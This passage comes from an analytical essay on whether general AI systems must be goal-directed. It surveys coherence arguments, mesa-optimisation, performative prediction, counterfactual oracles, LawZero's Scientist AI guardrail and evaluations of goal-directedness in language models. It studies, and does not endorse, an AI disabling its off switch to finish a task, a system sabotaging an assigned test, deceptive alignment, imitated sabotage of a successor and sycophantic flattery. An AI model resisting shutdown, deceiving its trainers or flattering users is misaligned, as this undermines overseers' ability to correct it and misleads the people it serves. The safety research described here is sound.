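Any policy maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, so even a robot that just twitches on the floor maximises a utility function. If maximising utility is enough for having goals, then everything has goals, and that gives no reason to worry about advanced AI in particular. Shah treats how likely people are to choose to build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

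The tea drinker's mistake seems obvious only because we assume that it cares about drinks and pennies. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where they started with less money, but they may have wanted the trip. The theorem doesn't limit what a system may care about, so the coherence argument also needs the premise that the system cares mainly about outcomes rather than the sequence of events that leads to them.

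*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses a connection: if modelling a system as a utility maximiser is useful, the system's behavior is goal-directed. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot isn't useful, because writing it down requires already knowing every twitch. Orseau and colleagues' test relies on the same idea, favouring the agent explanation only when it predicts behavior better than a device explanation. This is a good account of what a goal is, but it doesn't rescue the original argument, because the theorem guarantees only that a utility function exists, not that it is useful.

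Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence rules out no behavior, but thinks it can still make some behavior more likely. She judges a system's choices by whether they fit the preferences it really has, even if an observer could invent other preferences that would fit them.

Her example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership that includes less than the 5-dollar one did. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently each time, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence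 of deals. The waste gives the program a reason to revise its preferences if it can, gives its makers a reason to fix it, and gives less wasteful rivals an advantage.

Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed. For example, a creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to become attached to one exact sequence of trades or develop an unrelated desire. It will want roughly what it wanted before but waste less effort working against itself. Similarly, a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different priorities achieves less than it would under any one of them.

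Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also notes that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. This is the most important limit for the question of generality. AI Impacts, which published her essay, agrees in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

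Predictors can be incoherent too, but pressure towards coherence can improve a pure predictor without giving it goals. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60 per cent and no rain a probability of 60 per cent. Someone betting on these forecasts might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1. The forecaster can correct this by making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, without acquiring any preference about the weather.

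### Does a general agent need general desires?

Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, start from the belief-desire model, in which agents act in ways that they believe will bring about what they desire. A person who knows which shop sells milk will not go there without some desire that the trip would serve. Jebari and Lundborg apply this model to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

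1. Acting intentionally requires desires as well as beliefs.
2. A general agent can act in many kinds of situations, so its desires must bear on all of them.
3. Desires can only be reinforced from within, so a system whose desires all concern one domain can't acquire desires about others.
4. AlphaZero's desires concern only board games, so it can't become a general agent.

The first two steps tie broad agency to broad goals. The conclusion is reassuring because it means a narrow system won't become a general agent by accident.

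Ngo replied that the third step leads to a regress. If a system can get desires in a domain only from desires it already has there, it could never get its first one. Yet an AI that trains on the video game StarCraft starts without desires and ends up wanting to win, at least in the sense that AlphaZero has desires. Ngo distinguishes two ways of acquiring desires. A system may work out that something would help it get what it already wants, or training may change the system itself. Jebari and Lundborg's restriction might apply to the first, but it does not apply to training.

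They could answer that the system and its training process together were a general agent from the start. Ngo considers this a stretch. Evolution produced general agents, but evolution itself is a simple, blind process, and so is the process that updates a network.

Ngo also noticed that Jebari and Lundborg misquoted Legg and Hutter by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals, where the original has only "goals". The extra word matters because it would make a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock superintelligent.

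Part of the disagreement is about what the word "desire" means. According to Jebari and Lundborg, a thermostat has no desire about the temperature of a room, only an "unproductive" desire to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading. Ngo would not call this a desire at all, since by that standard rocks have desires too. However the word is used, a robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible before it breaks has a reason to protect its battery, unlike a robot whose code just makes it twitch.

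Even if the belief-desire model is correct, a general agent might need only one desire. If it wanted to complete whatever task someone gave it, that desire would apply in every domain, and it would use its beliefs to work out how to complete each task. GPT-6 Astra came close to this in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, where it worked out the intermediate goals after being told only to win. The belief-desire model also has no bearing on intelligent systems that don't act. Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities to all computable data without desiring anything. Jebari and Lundborg's model implies that it is not an agent, but it could still be general.

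### The argument from hard problems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online material, they describe a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They compare two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth is better at getting everywhere else.

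A map is useful to Beth only when she has a destination. Soares had argued in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that sticking to a destination is a large part of what makes a system good at hard tasks. His argument has four steps:

1. Long and novel tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. To succeed reliably, a system must get past each obstacle and then turn back towards the same result.
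3. A system that brings about the same result from many starting points, despite many obstacles, wants that result "in the behaviorist sense".
4. Therefore a system that reliably succeeds at such tasks wants things.

Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to describe it as having a goal. Soares is describing behavior here and makes no claim about feelings.

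Soares finds the connection almost tautological, and given this definition of wanting, it nearly is. *jdp reviews iabied*, a review of the book, criticizes it for spending an entire chapter arguing for a behaviorist definition of "want". The definition is reasonable, since Shah's and Orseau's tests also rely on behavior. But under this definition, the conclusion adds little to the observation that such a system keeps succeeding despite obstacles.

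The argument is stronger when combined with a practical limit on memory. A sufficiently large look-up table could get past every obstacle without representing any result, but a task with 100 steps and ten possible observations at each step could require $10^{100}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system must use something much more compact, and the obvious candidate is a target combined with a general method for reaching it.

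In 2023 Soares saw AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires as the same fact. Models have since become much better at long tasks. Results from ARC Prize's games fit his prediction, because a player has to abandon ideas that don't work and keep looking for a way to win. By Soares's standard, GPT-6 Astra wants to win while the game lasts.

But some long tasks require less persistence than they seem to. One of Soares's examples is writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. A writer could decide on the ending, write it in a note and then hint at it in each chapter. Each step would need only the note and the text so far. Designing a rocket may also require less persistence than running a rocket company, because a designer can know most of the requirements in advance, while competitors and suppliers keep changing a company's situation.

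The persistence can also come from outside the model. Suppose a person asks a language model how to achieve something, follows the advice until it fails, then asks again and describes the new obstacle. In this case, the person keeps steering towards the result. If a scaffold sends the questions instead, the model and scaffold together want the result in Soares's sense, and an engineer can read the goal in the scaffold's code. Soares's conclusion still holds for the combined system, which is what acts. But it doesn't follow that the model has a goal when it runs alone, or that people can't see and change the combined system's goal.

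### Assigned tasks and goals that outlast them

Soares then warns that a system skilled at getting past obstacles would treat people trying to shut it down as another obstacle. This does not follow from the four steps alone, because a system can be very persistent at a task without caring about anything once the task is over.

Suppose a manager asks two coding systems to fix a bug by Friday. The first has no goal beyond its current assignment, while the second has a lasting goal of keeping the software free of bugs. Both find a way around a broken test server and finish on time. The manager then asks them to put the bug back to test an alarm. The first system does so, but the second has a reason to refuse or to sabotage the test.

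Changing their assignment reveals this difference, which their success at the original job could not. Reversing the rules does much the same in Shah's tic-tac-toe example. A minimax program that reads the new rules stops trying to make three in a row, but a program with the old goal built in keeps trying. Soares's argument gives good reason to expect a system to persist within a task, but no reason to expect it to keep pursuing the task's goal after someone replaces that goal.

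A temporary goal can still give a system a reason to resist shutdown while the goal lasts. As *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of fixing a bug by Friday if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its manager will shut it down before it can finish. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. Disabling the off switch would raise it to 95 per cent. A system that cared only about fixing the bug by Friday would have a reason to do this, although the reason would disappear once the bug was fixed. A system whose assignment put stopping on request ahead of fixing the bug would not have this reason.

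The scope of a goal matters as well as its duration. A chess program pursues checkmate with superhuman skill, but it doesn't try to protect its power supply, because it searches only over moves on the board. A coding system with access to a company's servers has many more ways to improve its chances of achieving its goal.

A critical review posted with *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* suggests three ways to avoid the outcome that Soares fears. A system could want to complete a long task but want even more to be helpful and act with integrity, as many people do. Its developers might be able to shape its wants so that turning against people would not appeal to it, even in new situations. Or people could resist the economic pressure to build systems that pursue long-term goals autonomously, and keep humans involved instead. The reviewer acknowledges that each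 approach faces many challenges. The first two still allow systems to pursue long-term goals autonomously, so they depend on getting those systems' goals right.

The distinction between assigned and lasting goals matters less in practice when assignments are very long. An AI that ran a company for ten years would need most of the traits on Ngo's list, and Ngo expects such work to require choosing actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades. Its owners might still be able to replace its goal at any time, but they could go for years without finding out whether it would accept the change.

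### Necessity, tendency or neither

Of these three arguments, only the one from hard problems shows that goals are necessary, and only under certain conditions. If a system must carry out long, unpredictable tasks by itself, it has to keep steering towards a result until each task is finished. A system must therefore be goal-directed to count as general on a measure that gives such tasks enough weight. But this requirement comes from the length and unpredictability of the tasks, and a system could answer questions on every subject without being goal-directed. Even on the hardest tasks, the goal can be one that someone assigns and later withdraws.

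The coherence argument, with Grace's revision, supports the view that systems that already have preferences will probably come to pursue them more consistently if they can correct themselves, if their makers can correct them, or if they face competition. It gives no reason to expect a system without preferences to develop any.

Jebari and Lundborg's argument shows at most that an agent needs desires relevant to whatever it does, and one general desire to complete assigned tasks could meet that requirement. None of the three arguments shows that a general system must have goals that outlast its tasks, though a system may still acquire such goals from training.

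## Can training a predictor produce goals anyway?

Solomonoff induction shows that a fully general predictor without goals is possible in principle, but modern predictors are produced by training. Developers choose an objective, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well. Even if the objective is accurate prediction, the trained system could choose its outputs for their effects. This could happen because the system imitates people who have goals, because developers reward it for the effects of its outputs, because training produces a search process inside it, or because its forecasts change the events they describe.

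### Imitating people with goals

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they usually wanted something. To predict the next email in a negotiation, a model has to infer what the sender wants. Inferring that goal doesn't give it to the model, just as a biographer can understand Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them.

The difference becomes less clear when developers use predictions as actions. Suppose that, in the training text, 3 per cent of employees who learn that they will be replaced secretly sabotage their successor. A well-calibrated model gives sabotage a probability of 3 per cent, which is a correct estimate about employees. But if a scaffold puts the model in the employee's position, samples an action from its predictions and carries it out, the combined system will sabotage its successor about 3 per cent of the time.

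*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) argues that pretraining on human text plausibly leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Better prediction can make the imitation more goal-directed. If a determined saboteur's first attempt is blocked, a good model will predict that the saboteur tries another way, while a crude model may not. Still, the goal belongs to the character the model is imitating, and it may vanish when the text moves on to someone else. Imitation alone therefore gives little reason to expect one goal that persists across all of a model's uses.

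### Rewards for effects on people and the world

After pretraining, developers usually train models further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The reward depends on an answer's effect on the person judging it. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work, and the model estimates a 20 per cent chance. If evaluators approve of a frank answer half the time and an encouraging one 70 per cent of the time, training will favour encouragement, whatever the model predicts. Bengio and colleagues cite this flattery, known as sycophancy, as an existing form of misalignment.

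A model could learn to flatter without representing approval as a goal, because a simple habit of encouragement would earn most of the reward. But a system that works out what each evaluator wants to hear will win approval in more situations, so rewarding approval across varied situations favours systems that aim at it. Rewards for results outside the conversation, such as closing a sale, favour systems that steer the world more directly.

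Training with rewards favors accuracy if evaluators check the facts carefully, but it still selects answers for their effects. A developer can create the same pressure without an explicit reward by releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one users like best.

### A search process inside the model

A model might also learn to search for good plans because searching helps it with its training task. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard analysis of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Like Ngo, they separated what a system was selected to do well from what it pursues itself. They called a learned model a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents.

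A model's internal objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may skilfully navigate to the red objects.

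Hubinger and colleagues also offered a simple model of when training would produce such a search. They measured optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and the system will face $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Training can prepare a policy for every situation, which divides its effort by $N$. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search process that contributes $x$ bits in whichever situation arises. The best amount of search is:

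$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

To see how this works, let $P$ be 1,000 and suppose that $f(x) = x^2$, so that better search becomes steadily harder to build:

| Situations, $N$ | Best amount of search, $x^*$ | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |

Search is hardly useful when a system has to handle only two situations, but it accounts for most of the performance when there are 50. This argument connects goals to generality more directly than the other arguments that training produces goals, because the pressure towards search grows with the variety of situations.

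Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model and gave other considerations on both sides. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so training biased toward short programs could find a general maze-solver even from a single maze. A model that predicts people may also need machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could reuse to make its own plans. But a limit on running time favours stored rules over search. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if most of the algorithm has to be in place before it helps.

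Even if a predictor learns to search, it need not search for ways to change the world. It might look for the explanation that best fits a measurement, or a proof that settles a conjecture. It would count as an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but it would rank explanations or proofs rather than the effects of announcing them. When a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its outputs can't affect that text, so ranking outputs by their effects would not improve its score.

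We can't rule out such a ranking from the training score either. Hubinger and colleagues described an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective performs well in training because doing so serves that objective. It could score the same as an honest predictor.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose that announcing a 99 per cent chance of some event makes it 99 per cent likely, while announcing a 60 per cent chance makes it 60 per cent likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as the forecast implies. But they don't score equally well under log loss, the pretraining penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, if announcing $p$ makes the event happen with probability $p$, the expected penalty is:

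$$L(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected log loss of a calibrated forecast is about 0.056 at 99 per cent and 0.673 at 60 per cent. If a developer publishes forecasts from two models and keeps whichever turns out more accurate, it will usually keep the one that announces 99 per cent. Repeating this selection many times favours models that make the world predictable, even though nobody has rewarded any particular outcome.

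Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

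Three forecasts make themselves true: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Log loss ranks these and two other forecasts as follows:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | about 94% | 0.252 |

Announcing a 10 per cent chance of a run earns the same score as announcing 90 per cent, although the first forecast probably leaves the bank safe and the second probably ruins it. The best score comes from announcing about 97 per cent, which is slightly dishonest and makes a run almost certain. A forecaster that cared only about its expected score would choose that forecast even if it had no interest in banks.

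This also happens with scoring rules other than log loss. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast earns the best expected score whenever forecasts can't influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are cases where only one forecast would be accurate once made, but a different forecast scores better. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. Each forecaster's reward depends on how far it beats its rival, so it gains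 nothing by making the outcome easier for both to predict.

Whether real training produces this effect depends on how the updates work. Suppose developers publish a forecast of 55 per cent for many similar banks, observe runs at about 54 per cent of them, and adjust the forecast to match. Repeating this takes the forecast down to 10 per cent. If they had started at 65 per cent, it would have climbed to 90. The final forecast depends on the starting one because each update treats the observed results as fixed and never compares the scores of different possible worlds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts without favouring the more predictable world. The danger comes from training that compares forecasts by their accuracy after people have acted on them.

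### Oracles that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied the same problem in oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, maximises reward, and can find an answer that would get people to release it, and being released would give it the highest possible reward.

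Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The reward is:

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

Here $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it can't gain anything by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to give the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle no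 longer has an incentive to influence it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6, while a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned to predict a world without its forecasts, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw its answers but not when the public did.

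A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the warning and prevent what it predicts. The oracle could, for example, predict the flood a town would suffer if nobody read the warning. But it can't directly predict what will happen once people have read its answer.

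Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, though a "yes" may still be self-fulfilling. Both designs are meant to control a system that already maximises reward, and they leave open whether developers could train a predictor that has no goals.

### Scientist AI

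Bengio and colleagues argue that training a predictor could produce goals. Their design, Scientist AI, is the main project of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that grew out of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's worries about advanced AI. Scientist AI centres on a predictor that receives a question $y$ and some context $x$, and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The predictor is trained to match the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a broad range of causal theories and updates on a fixed set of data.

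Before training, software rewrites the data so that each record is either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, computation results and proved theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said it and when. For example, "The earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular society claimed this in a particular year. The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

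For example, suppose ten sellers review a remedy and nine praise it. A model that imitates text would learn to praise the remedy. But suppose each seller had a 95 per cent chance of praising it if it worked and a 90 per cent chance if it didn't. Someone who began at even odds and treated the reviews as independent evidence would conclude that the remedy had about a 45 per cent chance of working. Similarly, a predictor that treats text as evidence would take a message in which someone begs not to be switched off as evidence about that person, and would have no reason to continue it in the first person.

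Most records would be claims, so Bengio and colleagues need a way for the predictor to learn about the facts behind them. They require it to consider whether a claim is true whenever it tries to explain why someone made it. They expect the predictor to favor facts as explanations, since one fact about a chemical can account for thousands of statements by different people in different languages. They also do not start from an ordinary pretrained language model, which might already have learned to imitate human drives.

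### Training that ignores consequences

The other central rule is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and developers can't choose between versions by how well they performed after release. Real-world results may enter the data for a later run as ordinary observations. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but no update rewards it for causing them.

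Bengio and colleagues also give this rule a mathematical form, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and any probability between a quarter and three quarters that the predictor gives to a step right becomes the true probability. The predictor could drive the counter towards +5 by giving the higher probability to "right" below 5 and to "left" above it, and all its forecasts would be calibrated. Swapping left and right would turn it into a predictor that drives the counter towards −5. A predictor that satisfies the condition has to be the same after the swap, so it can't drive the counter towards either number. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still drive the counter towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained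 predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

When a forecast can affect events, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. A scaffold then looks for an announcement that would come true. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, it could announce 10 per cent rather than 90 because a run would do harm. This choice involves a goal, but the goal is written in the scaffold's code.

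A guardrail checks each answer before the scaffold releases it. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm, $H$, would be with and without the answer, and compares the two on a log-odds scale:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, $\Delta$ is about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives almost the same $\Delta$, so the guardrail is strict about small risks. But it relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it would release dangerous answers if the predictor consistently underestimated harm.

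### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that training produces such a predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering. They define this increase using the ideal Bayesian reasoner's probabilities.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training:

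$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one in a billion random predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof multiplies the two numbers within each band and averages the results over the bands, so the strength of the bound depends almost entirely on whether those numbers are small.

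To argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

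That number is so small almost entirely because the calculation assumes independence. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it approve every message from this chatbot, the dangerous fraction would be at least $10^{-6}$. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful mistakes hardly affected the training loss.

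A search process inside the predictor is the most worrying kind of common cause, because a single internal objective could coordinate thousands of mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that training does not directly reward such a process, so it could become common only if it happened to be linked to something that training does reward. Hubinger and colleagues had already described one possible link, which is that search can help a system handle varied tasks. That kind of search need not aim at anything harmful, but it makes the size of $C_{\text{bad}}$ hard to judge from general principles.

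The design separates claims from facts and ignores consequences, which removes the obvious pressures to imitate drives, seek approval and make self-fulfilling forecasts. To avoid a harmful internal search, it relies mainly on such searches being rare.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem is one part of a longer argument with several other assumptions:

| Assumption | What it supports | Its status |
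|---|---|---|
| Software can separate facts from claims reliably | Honest answers | Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must do but give no finished algorithm |
| Facts explain the data better than claims alone, and the predictor understands questions as people intend them | Honest answers | Informal arguments, with experiments still to come |
| The range of theories includes a correct one, the data reveal enough about it, and training approaches the ideal probabilities | Accuracy | Premises of the argument; the guarantees concern unlimited data and computing power |
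| Neither the prior nor the data favour a harmful result by design | Accuracy and safety | A premise; deliberate attacks on the data are outside the argument |
| Training ignores consequences | Safety | Developers can forbid explicit signals, but the mathematical symmetry is hard to test |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Safety during training | A structural argument, without a proof for any specific harm |
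| Training does not greatly multiply them | Safety during training | A plausibility argument from the lack of a direct signal |
| Even the ideal probabilities, with the guardrail, keep total risk acceptable | Safety in use | Developers must check or assume this for each use, since many small risks can add up |
| Withholding an answer is the safe default | The guardrail | True in some settings but not in others, such as an emergency |

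A weaker result doesn't depend on the claims about rarity. If training converges to the ideal probabilities, and those probabilities are safe with the guardrail, the finished predictor is safe too. This doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor partway through training, and no real training run fully converges.

A system can also be safe according to the ideal probabilities but unsafe in fact. If the data contain no hint that a chemical is toxic, the ideal reasoner will miss the danger, and so will the guardrail. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes like this one, misuse, attempts to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. It also only partly solves the problem of hidden knowledge, because a network might hold information that it can't express as a statement, and auditors who read its stated reasons would miss it.

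Bengio and colleagues claim that dangerous predictors are rare, and they suggest a way to test this. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search can easily miss something that rare.

LawZero's Scientist AI was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate aim was a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's main components at scale. Attaching a guardrail to an existing model would usefully test the predictor's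 honesty, but it would not remove any goals the model had already acquired.

### Experiments, tools and what to think about

One objection is that good learners are active. If everyone in the data had pulled only the left lever of the two-lever machine, someone would have to decide to try the right lever to learn what it does. Scientists run experiments, look things up, write programs and choose which ideas to pursue. More active systems may outcompete a predictor that can't do these things, but a predictor that can do them seems to need goals.

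Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can be active while the predictor stays disinterested. A scaffold can search databases, run code and order experiments while a guardrail checks its actions. The results reach the predictor only as information about the current question. For example, a scaffold could ask the predictor which lever would provide more information, have someone pull that lever 100 times, and then ask the original question again. The preference for learning about levers would be in the scaffold's code, where people could read and change it.

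Choosing what to think about works in a similar way. No system can consider every statement that might bear on a question, so a trained component called the Explainer proposes a few, such as a sketch of a proof. The predictor then estimates how likely each is to be true. The Explainer learns to choose statements that improve predictions, not ones that would have some effect on the world.

This answers the claim that the predictor itself must have goals, because the ranking needed to choose an experiment can be outside the predictor. The answer is less convincing once the part that chooses experiments also learns. An experiment can reduce prediction error by teaching the system something or by making the world simpler. For example, a system forecasting the size of a mouse colony would become very accurate by choosing an experiment that killed all the mice. Bengio and colleagues would therefore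 reward a learned tool-chooser only for better matching the ideal probabilities, not for its effects on the world. But they leave to future work both the design of a Scientist AI that uses tools and the question of whether this rule would work when the tools change the world.

They also leave open how well such a system would compete with agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Training the predictor on those results might make it more capable, but it would bring back the selection for consequences that the design is meant to exclude.

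## What experiments on language models show

If generality leads to goal-directedness, more capable language models should be more goal-directed. This is hard to test because a more capable model will reach more of its assigned goals even if it is no more goal-directed. A measure of goal-directedness therefore has to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses that ability.

### Using abilities for an assigned goal

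Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's average reward on a task with the reward its own abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbf{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbf{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbf{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbf{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here "random" is an agent that acts at random, and "able" is an agent that makes full use of the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

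In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. To find out how well the model measures, Everitt and colleagues separately ask it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. Suppose random stacking gives 15 centimetres on average, the simulated agent 18 and the model 17. The model's goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly might average only 16.5 centimetres and still score 1, if an agent simulated with its measurement errors also averages 16.5.

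Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but then started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

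The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property. But the order had little to do with ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, yet did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build. This is evidence against the idea that goal-directedness simply rises with ability, although the study covered only eight models, all of them now old. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

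The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks goals. The model may be pursuing a different one. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on moving through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model seems to combine real pursuit of the goal with a learned tendency to move towards objects that usually matter in such games.

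The model also made more mistakes in larger mazes, which could mean that it pursued the goal less steadily or that it lost track of the layout. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some of the wrong moves may therefore come from errors in the map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The study tested only one model, so it can't show a trend with ability.

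### Consistent preferences

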